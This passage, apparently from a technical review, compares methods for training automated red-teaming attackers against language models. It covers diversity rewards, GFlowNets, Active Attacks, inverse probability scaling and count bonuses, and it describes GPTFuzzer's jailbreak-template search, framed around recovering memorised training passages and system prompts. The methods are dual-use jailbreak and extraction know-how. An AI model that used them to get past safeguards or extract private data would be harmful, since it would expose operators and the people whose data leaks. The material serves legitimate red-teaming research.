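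Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on an average of 65% of requests across eight target models, compared with 52% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Its diversity scores averaged about 0.98, compared with 0.92 for AutoDAN-Turbo. The ranking reward probably explains only part of this, because the attacker had first learned to imitate 2,000 attacks chosen for their variety. Without that step, but with the same rewards, diversity averaged about 0.86, below AutoDAN-Turbo. The starting attacks therefore seem to have mattered a great deal, as a fuzzer's first seeds do. Guo and colleagues also found that the later stages of training generally raised success and lowered diversity.

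Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, use a bonus that does measure the size of the differences. Their attacker holds a conversation of up to five turns with the target, and at each turn they compare the prompts from a group of ten conversations. The bonus for prompt i is

dᵢ = log( det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) )

L is a table of similarities between every pair of prompts in the group, L₋ᵢ is the same table without prompt i, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the calculation stable. The determinant (det) measures the volume that the prompts' embeddings span. It is large when the embeddings point in different directions and small when they nearly coincide, so dᵢ measures how much prompt i adds to the group's spread.

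The bonus shrinks as a prompt is repeated within a group. If k prompts in the group are identical and have nothing in common with the others, and every embedding has length 1, each copy gets log(1 + 1/k). A unique prompt gets 0.69, two copies get 0.41 each, and ten copies get 0.10 each. For large k the bonus is close to 1/k, so it works much like AFLFast's division by f(i), except that the count covers only ten prompts and starts again with the next group.

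The attacker receives the bonus only for prompts whose own reward reaches a threshold. Without that condition, an unusual prompt that the target refused could receive as large a bonus as an unusual prompt that succeeded. Park and colleagues treat the bonus as optional and tried it on three versions of their attacker. It made the prompts more varied and lowered average success rates by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points. That drop is small, but the success criterion is lenient, since a request counts as successful if any of three conversations works.

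Comparing prompts within a group encourages the attacker to vary them within that group, but not to try new ones at later training steps. It could write the same ten varied prompts at every step and receive the full bonus each time. This is a serious weakness for a tester who wants to recover many different passages.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Diversity bonuses add a second objective to RL, which otherwise still rewards the attacker most for writing the single best prompt. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose only three prompts exist, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The best policy for ordinary RL always writes the first one, while the best policy for a GFlowNet writes them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time.

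Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, train the attacker to minimise

( log Z + log p(x) − log R(x) )²

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, R(x) is the reward, and Z is an estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts, which the attacker learns as it goes. The expression is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z. If the attacker writes a successful prompt more often than its reward justifies, training makes that prompt less likely. Ordinary RL would keep reinforcing it.

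The attacker can also learn from stored prompts, because the prompt x need not come from the current policy. Lee and colleagues draw about half of the attacker's training examples from them, which keeps earlier discoveries in use much as a fuzzer's queue does.

The reward is roughly

R(x) = (harmfulness of the response)^(1/β) × (fluency of the prompt)^(1/γ)

where fluency is the probability that the original language model gives to the prompt. The two constants are hard to set. If one prompt scores 0.9 for harmfulness and an equally fluent one scores 0.45, the attacker should write the first twice as often when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it should write the first 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often, which is close to mode collapse again. A very small β also attracts the attacker to strange prompts that exploit the classifier's mistakes, while a small γ produces fluent prompts that do no harm.

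Lee and colleagues give an example of three grammatical prompts that all score very high for harmfulness. The original model assigns one of them such a high probability that its total reward is more than 10²⁴ times that of either of the others. An attacker that followed this reward exactly would almost never write the other two.

The remedy is to collect every prompt that meets a minimum standard for both harmfulness and fluency, then train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them. A prompt that barely passed then counts as much as the best one. This second stage takes less than 5% of the total training time.

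Estimating Z is another weak point. *Stable-GFlowNet* reports that GFlowNets are unstable to train and still prone to mode collapse, especially when the rewards are noisy. It avoids estimating Z by comparing prompts in pairs. The ratio of two prompts' probabilities should equal the ratio of their rewards, because Z cancels out. The method also filters out noisy rewards and discourages gibberish, which an attacker can otherwise get stuck on.

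Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet could neglect most of a target's failures, because it assigns probability to prompts, and many more prompts trigger some failures than others. Suppose a million wordings trigger one failure, a hundred trigger another, and all earn the same reward. The attacker will trigger the first failure 10,000 times as often as the second. If both failures were memorised passages, it would use nearly all its queries on the easier one to elicit.

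### Changing the target

In *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), the attacker trains for a while with a GFlowNet objective, and the tester then trains the target to refuse the prompts the attacker has found. Those prompts and similar ones now earn little reward, so the attacker, which restarts from its original weights with an empty store of prompts, has to look for failures that the target still has. The tester keeps the prompts from every round and trains a final attacker on all of them. The variety of the prompts stopped growing after about five rounds.

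In Tava's experiment, retraining the target delayed mode collapse but didn't prevent it. Restarting the attacker between rounds may help, since a loss of variety in one round then doesn't carry over to the next.

Yun and colleagues judged variety by the kind of harm as well as by the wording. They used Llama Guard 2, a classifier that sorts harmful content into 11 hazard categories, and published sample prompts from four attackers against a small Qwen model:

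- With REINFORCE, a simple RL algorithm, the attacker asked how to get into a secure network again and again, in almost the same words. Every sample fell under non-violent crime.
- With PPO and a novelty reward, the prompts varied more but all asked about weaknesses in computer networks, which is again non-violent crime.
- With a GFlowNet, every sample asked how to find out where someone lives or is staying. The classifier files this under privacy, though it has nothing to do with leaking training data or system prompts.
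- With Active Attacks, the samples covered 6 of the 11 categories.

The six samples per attacker illustrate the contrast, but they are too few to show how often each category came up. One of the six from Active Attacks is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, which the classifier flagged as specialised advice. Some of the extra breadth may therefore come from the classifier's false alarms.

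Yun and colleagues also calculated how often two of an attacker's prompts fell into different hazard categories, and the results were consistent with the samples. The attackers that used a novelty reward or a plain GFlowNet scored fairly well on ordinary embedding distance but poorly on this measure, while Active Attacks scored well on it.

The most useful experiment tests each attacker against a target trained to refuse the other's prompts. If two attackers find the same failures, training against either one should stop both. On the small Qwen model, 31.28% of the prompts from Active Attacks still worked after the target had trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts. Only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts worked on a target trained against Active Attacks. Yun and colleagues describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio is that high largely because the second number is so small.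 Across all four targets, the averages were about 28% and 0.2%. The three runs on the Qwen model also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 points around the 31%. The difference is still large and suggests that Active Attacks found failures that the GFlowNet had missed.

The method added about 6% to the training time. It was also less reliable against targets that had received no extra safety training, where about 89% of its prompts worked on average, compared with 97% for the plain GFlowNet. A bigger obstacle for outside testers is that the method requires retraining the target, which is impossible through a chat interface.

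An attacker could exploit this method by rewording a prompt that triggers the same failure. If the target has learned to refuse only a certain kind of phrasing, the reworded prompt earns full reward in the next round. Someone looking for memorised passages could guard against this without retraining the target, by giving no reward for a passage the attacker has already recovered, however the new prompt is worded.

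### Remembering what worked

ReMAS has no diversity term in its reward. It keeps the attacker's examples varied by drawing strategies at random from a pool, but only during training. At test time, Jia and colleagues use the highest-scoring strategies, so the random draws don't help the finished attacker produce varied attacks. That is reasonable for system prompts, where one success is enough.

Ranking the pool's entries by improvement places a rewrite that raises the reward from 0.1 to 0.7 above one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.95, even though the second recovers more of the system prompt. The ranking also doesn't account for similarity between entries, so a thousand rewordings of one trick could fill the pool, and a random draw would then return the same trick.

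### Varied prompts and varied failures

Most of these methods reward or measure differences between prompts, while a tester usually wants to find different failures. A set of prompts can score well on diversity and still find few different failures. Beutel and colleagues reported that the curiosity attacker's attacks seemed highly diverse by their metrics but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye".

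Average distance is also a poor guide to how much an attacker has covered. If an attacker rotates evenly among ten completely unrelated prompts, 90% of random pairs will differ, so the average distance will be 90% of the maximum. An attacker that rotates among a thousand unrelated prompts has tried a hundred times as many ideas, but its average distance is only slightly higher, at 99.9% of the maximum.

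Beutel and colleagues' attackers also show that varied goals can fail to produce varied responses. The reward for harmful content averaged two scores, one for meeting the assigned goal and one from a general moderation filter. When success meant that the filter flagged the response, the attackers trained on goals succeeded 79 to 89% of the time. When success meant that the target did what the goal asked, the attacker without a diversity reward succeeded 15% of the time, and the two with one succeeded 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to provoke any response that the filter would flag. The diversity reward made the prompts more varied, but those prompts achieved fewer of the goals. This problem didn't appear in the task with hidden instructions, where meeting the goal was the only way to succeed.

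Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may find weaknesses in the judge, the model that grades it, and receive credit for failures that the target doesn't have. A diversity reward could then lead the attacker to find a variety of grading errors. Park and colleagues reduce this risk by training with one judge and testing with another.

An alternative is to reward differences between the target's responses. Hong and colleagues tested such a reward, from work by Casper and colleagues, and found that it produced less varied prompts than their own method. They object that prompts with varied responses may be ones the attacker has already tried many times. But they measured the variety of prompts, which this reward isn't designed to increase, so their experiment can't show which method would uncover more kinds of failure. Rewarding varied responses would also reward refusals that differ only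 in wording, so a tester would need to restrict the reward to responses that contain a leak.

Privacy leaks are easier to tell apart than harmful responses. Two responses that contain the same training passage are clearly the same leak, whereas hazard categories are broad and classifiers assign them unreliably. The cross-attack test also has a simple equivalent for leaks that requires no retraining. A tester with access to the training data can give two attackers the same number of queries and count the passages that only one recovers.

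## Which parts of a power schedule have a counterpart in RL training?

An RL attacker has no explicit power schedule. Most parts of a fuzzer's loop have a counterpart in the attacker's training, but only energy has a close one.

| In a fuzzer | In RL training | Match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Starting prompt or request that the attacker works from | Partial | A fuzzer adds seeds as it runs, while the set of starting prompts usually stays the same |
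| Energy | Number of rollouts for each starting prompt | Close | Rollouts also change the policy |
| Path frequency, f(i) | Count of how often an outcome has occurred | Partial | The tester has to decide which responses count as the same outcome |
| Doubling of energy at each selection, 2^s(i) | Nothing in standard PPO or GRPO | Absent | A starting prompt usually gets the same number of rollouts every time |
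| Mutation operator | Policy | Partial | Operators stay fixed, while every update changes the policy |
| Queue | Archive of earlier prompts | Partial | Standard PPO and GRPO keep no archive, so the attacker's only memory is its weights |

A tester can therefore apply rarity weighting to an attacker in two places, the reward and the number of rollouts. Fuzzing researchers have already weighted the reward by rarity. *CovRL* (2024) describes a fuzzer for JavaScript engines in which a language model mutates the test programs and learns by RL from the coverage they achieve. The reward is higher for rare coverage because it uses TF-IDF, a formula from text search that gives more weight to terms that appear in few documents. CovRL thus trains the mutator to produce inputs that reach rare paths, whereas AFLFast generates more inputs for those paths.

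### Dividing the reward by an outcome's probability

The closest RL counterpart to dividing by f(i) is inverse probability scaling (IPS). Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) propose it in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* as a remedy for mode collapse in outcomes, the end results of rollouts. For a privacy attacker, an outcome could be the passage it recovered, regardless of the prompt it used.

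Ordinary RL maximises the expected reward, which is the sum of p(o) · r(o) over all outcomes o, where p(o) is the outcome's probability under the current policy and r(o) is its reward. Sinha and colleagues study a simplified policy that picks an outcome directly. Each outcome has a score, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient, which tells training how far to move each logit, is

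p_i · (r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The part in brackets is the advantage. The factor p_i appears because the policy learns about an outcome only when that outcome occurs. If two outcomes earn the same above-average reward, the more common one gets the larger push. That makes it more common still, and its next push is larger again. Collapse can therefore happen even after an attacker has found several equally good kinds of leak.

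IPS divides each reward by the outcome's current probability and treats that probability as a fixed number during the update. The factor p_i then cancels, and the gradient becomes

r_i − p_i · R

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. The gradient is zero when p_i = r_i / R, so training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. A GFlowNet aims for the same proportions, but over prompts, so it still favours passages that many different wordings recover. IPS aims to recover equally rewarded passages equally often.

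A penalty for drifting from the original model can keep equally rewarded outcomes from disappearing, so Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call collapse inevitable whatever entropy bonus or drift penalty the tester adds. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) point out in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that, with a penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to the original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Two equally rewarded outcomes therefore keep the ratio they had in the original model. But the penalty also preserves any initial imbalance between them, and if β is small, a slight difference in reward is enough to make the policy nearly deterministic.

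### A worked example with three kinds of leak

Suppose an attacker can obtain three kinds of leak, each with a reward of 1, and gets 0 when it fails. For each outcome, the table gives the two gradients and the energy that AFLFast would assign to a corresponding seed after 1,000 inputs, if the seeds were otherwise equal.

| Outcome | Probability | Ordinary gradient | Gradient with IPS | f | Relative energy in AFLFast |
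|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak A | 0.5 | 0.22 | −0.5 | 500 | 1 |
| Leak B | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.85 | 50 | 10 |
| Leak C | 0.005 | 0.0022 | 0.985 | 5 | 100 |
| No leak | 0.445 | −0.25 | −1.34 | 445 | 1.1 |

At the start, A is ten times as likely as B. If training adds each gradient to its logit once, ordinary RL makes A about 12 times as likely as B. With IPS, A becomes only 2.6 times as likely as B, and repeated small steps would bring each leak's probability to one third.

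IPS multiplies the rewards for A, B and C by 2, 20 and 200, the same 1:10:100 ratio as AFLFast's energies. The gradients for B and C are still nearly equal, because C's reward is ten times B's but C occurs a tenth as often. AFLFast has a seed for C in its queue and can start mutating it immediately, but the RL attacker has to wait until it produces C again by chance, which happens in only about 8% of groups of 16 rollouts.

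The "no leak" row shows another difference. AFLFast ignores whether a path led to a crash, so it would give a lot of energy to a rare path that didn't crash. IPS multiplies the reward, so a response with no leak still gets zero, however unusual it is. IPS can therefore stop an attacker from abandoning a rare leak it has already found, but it doesn't help the attacker find its first leak.

Partial credit for failures complicates this. An attacker that receives a reward of 0.05 for every failed attempt, as LeakAgent roughly does, would also produce each kind of failure with probability proportional to its reward. If the tester sorted failures into 100 kinds, their rewards would total 5, compared with 3 for the three leaks, and the attacker would fail more than 60% of the time. A tester using IPS would need to set the reward for clear failures to exactly zero or treat all failures as one outcome.

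### How IPS performs in practice

Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by an estimate of its probability. They use the outcome's share of its GRPO group as the estimate, because they can't get the true probability directly from the language model. If an outcome makes up half of the group, they divide its reward by 0.5. They set a minimum for the estimate to limit the size of the correction, and leave the rest of GRPO unchanged.

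Suppose a group of 16 contains eight A leaks, one B leak and seven failures. Ordinary GRPO gives every leak an advantage of about +0.9. With IPS and no floor, each A leak gets a reward of 2, the B leak gets 16, and the group average is 2. The advantages are then 0 for A, +3.7 for B and −0.5 for a failure, so the attacker learns almost entirely from the rare leak. If a group has only one kind of leak, IPS gives the same advantages as ordinary GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling.

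A small group also gives a poor estimate of how rare an outcome is. Any outcome that occurs once in a group of 16 has an estimated probability of 1/16, so B and C would get the same correction whenever each appears once. If there were a thousand equally likely passages, most groups would contain no repeats, and IPS would have little to correct even if the attacker had already recovered some of them hundreds of times.

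The simplest experiment has two equally rewarded destinations on a grid, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, then went to the easier one almost every time. With IPS, the policy kept going to both but still settled on a few paths to each. A privacy attacker trained with IPS might use only a few prompts per passage, which would matter little to a tester who wants to recover many passages.

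The experiment closest to counting distinct leaks uses HypoSpace, a benchmark in which every question has a known, finite set of valid answers. Sinha and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and measured how many of the valid answers it recovered. They compared IPS with ordinary GRPO and FlowRL, a method based on GFlowNets.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
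| Causal graphs that fit the observations | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Logical expressions that fit the data | 10% | 11% | 61% |

These gains are averages over five runs that barely differed, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the tasks are tiny, with graphs of four nodes, a 3 × 3 grid and two logical variables. A model that has memorised text contains far more passages to recover, and a group of rollouts can sample very few of them.

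The results also depend on the settings. The 44% recovery on causal graphs was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and floor. With groups of 32 and the same floor, recovery fell to 26%, and with groups of four it was 18%, barely better than ordinary GRPO.

In a drug-design test, IPS found 1,580 different molecules above a strict quality threshold, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established RL method. On a harder task with a lower threshold, IPS found 1,478 and REINVENT found one. Sinha and colleagues didn't run GRPO without IPS on these tasks, so part of the gain may come from GRPO rather than IPS.

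IPS suits attackers trained with GRPO, such as Tava's. It doesn't carry over directly to LeakAgent's PPO, which doesn't learn from the frequencies in a group.

### Bonuses for outcomes with low counts

RL researchers used counts to guide exploration long before language models. In the classic method, the agent earns an extra reward of β/√N for reaching a state, where N is the number of earlier visits and β sets the size of the bonus. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that the formula uses a square root because an agent's uncertainty about the consequences of an action shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent is most uncertain.

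For outcomes seen 500, 50 and 5 times, the bonuses are in the ratio 1:3.2:10, much flatter than AFLFast's 1:10:100. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N produces too little exploration to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. The proof doesn't apply to AFLFast because its energy is not a reward, but dividing energy by f(i) carries a similar danger, called cycle explosion.

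A count-based bonus rewards any rarely seen outcome, successful or not, so an attacker can earn it before finding a leak. In this respect, the bonus is closer to AFLFast than IPS is.

Counting is harder when states almost never repeat, as in video games, where nearly every screen is slightly different. Bellemare and colleagues therefore calculate a pseudo-count with a model that predicts how likely each state is. Let ρ be the model's probability for a state, and ρ′ its probability after the model has seen that state once more. The pseudo-count is

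ρ · (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A familiar state hardly changes the model's prediction, so the denominator is small and the count is high, whereas a new state changes it a lot and gets a low count. An agent with this bonus explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive estimate, the coin-flipping network. Every time a state occurs, the method generates a random set of +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict them from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of those generated for that state. After n visits, the square of that average is about 1/n, so the method can compute the bonus from the network's output without storing a count. *Count Counts* (2025) adds such a bonus to GRPO-style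 training of language models, using the model's internal representation of its text as the state. An attacker could use the same method to estimate how often it has seen similar responses, but the estimate would depend on which responses have similar representations.

### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues avoid the problem of states that never repeat by counting only final answers to maths questions. A model can write a vast number of different solutions, but even with a large sampling budget it gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. The bonus for answer a to question x is

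min( 1, 1/√N(x, a) )

where N(x, a) is how often the model has given that answer during training. To stop the model from collecting bonuses by simply tacking on an odd answer, training adjusts only the reasoning that leads to the answer.

The bonus helped the model solve more training questions and try more answers, but it didn't reliably improve results on new questions. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus encouraged the model to repeat wrong answers too often. A wrong answer to a maths question is always wrong, so the model learns nothing by repeating it.

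Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better and improved results on new questions across the models and datasets tested. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns extra reward until its count reaches four and a penalty after that. The method turns the bonus off when every answer in a group is correct, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid a correct answer just because it has given it often. A privacy tester looking for distinct leaks might keep the bonus on even then, since recovering the same passage again adds nothing.

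Song and colleagues also compared counts kept throughout training with counts inside the current group. Using the full history solved more questions during training. Penalising repeats within a group produced a finished model that gave 5.4 different answers per eight attempts at an unsolved question, compared with 4.9 for the full-history method and 4.8 for ordinary GRPO. A tester who records leaks throughout training would probably benefit more from the full history, while someone who plans to use the trained attacker on other models would have more reason to penalise repeats within a group.

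### Dividing rollouts unevenly

Ordinary GRPO gives each starting prompt the same number of rollouts, much as AFL gives its seeds roughly constant energy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, studied what this wastes when a model trains on maths problems. With eight rollouts per problem, more than 40% of the rollouts taught the model nothing, because every attempt in the group had succeeded or every attempt had failed. If a problem has success rate p, the expected number of rollouts before the model has seen at least one success and one failure is

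1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

This is 3 when p is 0.5 and about 100 when p is 0.01. For small p, it is close to 1/p_ij, the average number of inputs a fuzzer needs to reach a new path. At p = 0.01, the model needs 229 rollouts for a 90% chance of a mixed group.

Knapsack RL divides a fixed number of rollouts among problems to maximise total value. A problem's value is the chance of a mixed group (one with both successes and failures) multiplied by p(1 − p)², where p is the problem's success rate. The second factor estimates how much one update would improve the success rate, and it is highest at p = 1/3. Easy problems soon have a mixed group and need no more rollouts, so the surplus goes to harder ones. After eight rollouts each, a ninth adds about three times as much value on a problem with a 5% success rate as on one with 50%. At 1%, it adds only about a fifth as much as at 50%, because even a mixed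 group would improve the model very little.

In training, the method gave some problems as many as 93 rollouts without increasing the total number. Average scores on maths and science tests were about 2 to 4 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Li and colleagues estimate that getting the same gain without the method would take about twice the computation.

*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIP, a different way of dividing rollouts, aimed at making each update less noisy. For RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, the noise from a prompt with success rate p and n rollouts is proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1). VIP minimises the total noise by setting n − 1 in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), within upper and lower limits. A prompt that succeeds half the time then gets about five times as many rollouts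 as one that succeeds 1% of the time, whereas a rule that favours rare successes would give the first prompt fewer than the second.

Nguyen and colleagues tested such a rule, which gives more rollouts to prompts with lower predicted success. On one set of competition problems, a small model trained with RLOO and equal rollouts solved 18% of problems at least once in 32 attempts. It solved 25% with the rule that favours low success and 31% with VIP, which favours uncertain prompts. The comparison covers one small model and two small sets of problems, so it gives only modest support for either rule. VIP usually improved results elsewhere, but for one larger model the share of problems solved in 32 attempts fell from 45% to 34%.

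Both methods estimate how often a prompt succeeds. Neither tracks how often its outcome has occurred before, which is how AFLFast measures rarity. A starting prompt that recovers a passage a third of the time would rank high under both methods even if the passage were always the same. To search for distinct leaks, a tester could define success as recovering a passage that has not been recovered before. The rollouts would then go to prompts that still produce new passages, which is how EcoFuzz assigns energy to seeds. None of the allocation experiments involved red-teaming, so this idea is untested.

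### An archive to return to

A fuzzer can return to a partial success because it has saved the input. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that much of RL's difficulty with exploration comes from lacking this ability. They identify two problems: detachment, in which the agent loses track of a promising place it once reached, and derailment, in which its random exploratory actions prevent it from getting back there.

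Go-Explore keeps an archive of states and groups similar states into cells. It picks a cell, returns to it, explores from there and adds any new cells it finds. *TopoExplore* (2026) lists three counts that Go-Explore can use to choose a cell: how many times it has chosen the cell, how many times it has seen it, and how many times it has chosen it since doing so last led to a new cell. The first two correspond to AFLFast's s(i) and f(i), but AFLFast has no counterpart to the third.

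Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore's archive with a count-based bonus in a simulated task where a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf. Both methods used the same cells. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves. The agent with the bonus never earned the reward for reaching a shelf and found only a fraction of the cells, even with 50 times as much experience. The bonus favoured rare states, but the agent never learned to grasp the object reliably, so it couldn't return to the states from which further progress was possible.

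A tester can usually return to an earlier prompt easily by saving the text and sending it again. ReMAS's pool and the stored prompts in Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet allow this, although neither method selects entries by how rarely it has used them. Returning to a point in a long conversation is harder. Go-Explore can restore a simulator exactly or, if the simulator is deterministic, replay the actions that led to a state. But a chatbot may reply differently to the same messages, and the rest of the saved conversation may then no longer fit.

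### A policy that changes as it searches

An RL attacker can lose the ability to write prompts like one it saved earlier, because each update changes how it writes every prompt. AFL's mutation operators don't change, so they work on a saved seed the same way a week later.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measured how much a model loses this way by sampling 320 attempts at each of 150 problems at different points in RL training. By step 275, only 31% of the correct solutions from step 50 turned up again, and the model solved only 64% of the problems it had solved at step 50 and no new ones. Early training had helped, though. The share of workable opening moves that appeared in correct solutions rose from 18% before training to a peak of 54%, then fell to 25%. A tester who kept only the final attacker would miss much of what it could do earlier.

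Li and colleagues found a similar loss. After 1,000 training steps with Knapsack RL, their model failed every attempt at about 20% of the problems, though it had solved 577 of them at least once during training.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also reports that learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others, and that RL concentrates on problems the model can already solve. Training only on problems with low success rates reduced the damage. Song and colleagues found that when a model settled on one answer to the questions it had solved, its answers to unsolved questions also became less varied. Given the same number of attempts, the trained model eventually solved fewer training questions than the original model. An attacker that learns to elicit one kind of leak reliably could also become worse at finding others, even if no update directly discouraged it from looking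 for them.

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) proposes periodically reviewing problems the model has already mastered, which reduced forgetting without noticeably slowing the learning of new problems. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that RL damages a model's earlier general abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, and that forgetting closely tracks how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour. The drift penalty in many red-teaming set-ups may therefore protect some skills as well as fluency.

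A changing policy also makes old counts less reliable. If an attacker produced leak C five times early in training, that count is a poor guide to how likely C is after 200 updates. Knapsack RL uses success rates from the previous pass through the data, which Li and colleagues admit adds delay and noise. VIP instead predicts each prompt's current success rate from recent results on similar prompts, and its predictions were more accurate than a moving average. IPS also needs the current probability, so a count from all of training would give the wrong correction. A list of recovered passages stays accurate as the policy changes, because updating the attacker doesn't undo earlier recoveries.

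Unlike a power schedule, training can also change how many tries a leak takes. It could raise an attacker's probability of obtaining leak C from 0.005 to one third, which would cut the average from 200 tries to three. But if training on a more common leak lowers the probability from 0.005 to 0.00005, the average rises to 20,000 tries.

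## Does fuzzer-style seed selection work on prompts?

Several fuzzers search over prompts without training an attacker. They rewrite existing prompts with an ordinary language model that stays fixed throughout the search. Comparing two selection rules in such a fuzzer is therefore much like comparing AFL with AFLFast, which also share a mutation method.

### GPTFuzzer's loop

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, adapted AFL's loop to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The seeds are templates, texts with a slot for a harmful question. GPTFuzzer starts with 77 templates that people wrote by hand, then repeats these steps:

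1. Select a template from the pool.
2. Have ChatGPT rewrite it in one of five ways: imitate its style with new content, blend it with another template, lengthen it, shorten it or rephrase it.
3. Put the test questions into the new template and send them to the target.
4. Have a small classifier label each response as a success or a failure. On questions it hadn't trained on, the classifier was right 96% of the time.
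5. Add the new template to the pool if it succeeded on at least one question. Otherwise discard it.

In step 5, GPTFuzzer keeps only templates that succeed, a major change from AFL, which keeps any input that reaches new coverage. A software fuzzer that kept only successes would save nothing in the "bad!" example until it had guessed all four letters. GPTFuzzer partly makes up for this by testing each template on many questions. A template that works on just one question in 100 enters the pool, and later rewrites can build on it.

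### Selecting templates by past success

GPTFuzzer can use a rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which comes from research on bandit problems. It selects the seed with the highest

r̄ + c · √( 2 ln N / (n + 1) )

where r̄ is the seed's average reward, N is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the fuzzer has selected this seed, and c is a constant. The first term favours seeds that have done well, and the second favours seeds with few trials.

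Suppose c is 1 and the fuzzer has run for 500 rounds. A template with an average reward of 0.6 over 100 selections scores about 0.95. A template with an average of 0.1 over four selections scores about 1.68, so the fuzzer selects it next. If its average stays at 0.1, its score drops below the first template's after 13 more selections.

Yu and colleagues worried that UCB might lock on to an early success and its descendants. Their alternative, MCTS-Explore, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It arranges the pool as a family tree, with the 77 original templates below the root and each new template below the one it came from. To select a seed, the fuzzer starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest UCB score until it reaches a template with no descendants. MCTS-Explore makes two changes to the standard method:

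- **Early stopping.** At each step down the tree, the fuzzer has a probability p of stopping and using the template it has reached. Without this, it could never select a template again once that template had a descendant in the pool.
- **A penalty on long lineages.** A successful template earns max(reward − α · L, β), where L is the length of the path from the root to its parent. Long lines of descent therefore earn less, but a success never earns less than β.

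The fuzzer adds this adjusted reward to the averages of every template along the path. In later experiments the team set α to 0.1 and β to 0.2. The shortest path has a length of 2, because the root counts, so any success rate from 1% to 40% gives the same reward of 0.2. MCTS-Explore is therefore less sensitive than plain UCB to differences between weak templates.

### How the selection rules compared

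Yu and colleagues compared four seed-selection rules in attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the most resistant of their three main targets. Each run began with all 77 templates and was limited to 50,000 queries. The fuzzer tried each new template on 100 questions, so it could test only about 500 of them.

| Selection rule | Best template's success rate | Questions answered with any of the five best |
|---|---|---|
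| None (human-written templates only) | 20% | 47% |
| Random | 37% | 55% |
| Round-robin, in queue order | 29% | 59% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% |

The table gives a single figure for each rule, with no measure of spread. The team later repeated the comparison with an updated version, LLM-Fuzzer, running each rule five times on questions where all 77 templates had failed. Every average was within three points of the figure in the table, so the large advantage of the two success-guided rules is unlikely to be luck. MCTS-Explore's advantage over UCB is much less certain, because it was only about four points in the repeated runs, not much more than the standard deviation of MCTS-Explore's results. Standard tree search, without early stopping or the penalty, did slightly worse than UCB.

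Random selection did much better in software fuzzing, where Blackwell and Clark found that it matched or slightly beat an AFLFast-based scheduler. The size of the search probably explains much of the difference. A software fuzzer can run 500 inputs in a second, so it can try nearly every seed in a day. With only 500 prompt mutants, round-robin selection can give each of the 77 starting templates just six or seven, and 47 of those templates had failed on every question.

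Yu and colleagues' measures of success also favour concentrating on a few seeds. They scored each selection rule by its single best template and by its top five, so a fuzzer did well if it found one strong template and kept improving on it. Böhme and colleagues counted paths and bugs, which rewards a fuzzer for finding many different ones. A rule that spread its selections across more seeds might have found more kinds of weakness and still scored lower on GPTFuzzer's measures.

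Changing the mutations had about as large an effect as changing the selection rule. When GPTFuzzer could use only one of its five ways of rewriting templates, the best template's success rate ranged from 23% with shortening to 47% with blending, compared with 60% when it could use all five. Blackwell and Clark suspected that mutations are similarly important in software fuzzing.

### Good starting templates save queries

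Starting templates mattered a lot in short searches. Yu and colleagues allowed up to 500 queries for each of the 46 questions on which every human-written template had failed. They also repeated the 50,000-query search on all 100 questions with each set of starting templates.

| Starting templates | Short search: questions answered, of 46 | Short search: average queries | Long search: best template | Long search: any of the five best |
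|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five best | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

In the short search, starting from the five best templates took about a sixteenth as many queries as starting from templates that never worked as written. In the long search, those failed templates did about as well as any other starting set, so a few rewrites can evidently turn a template that fails into one that works.

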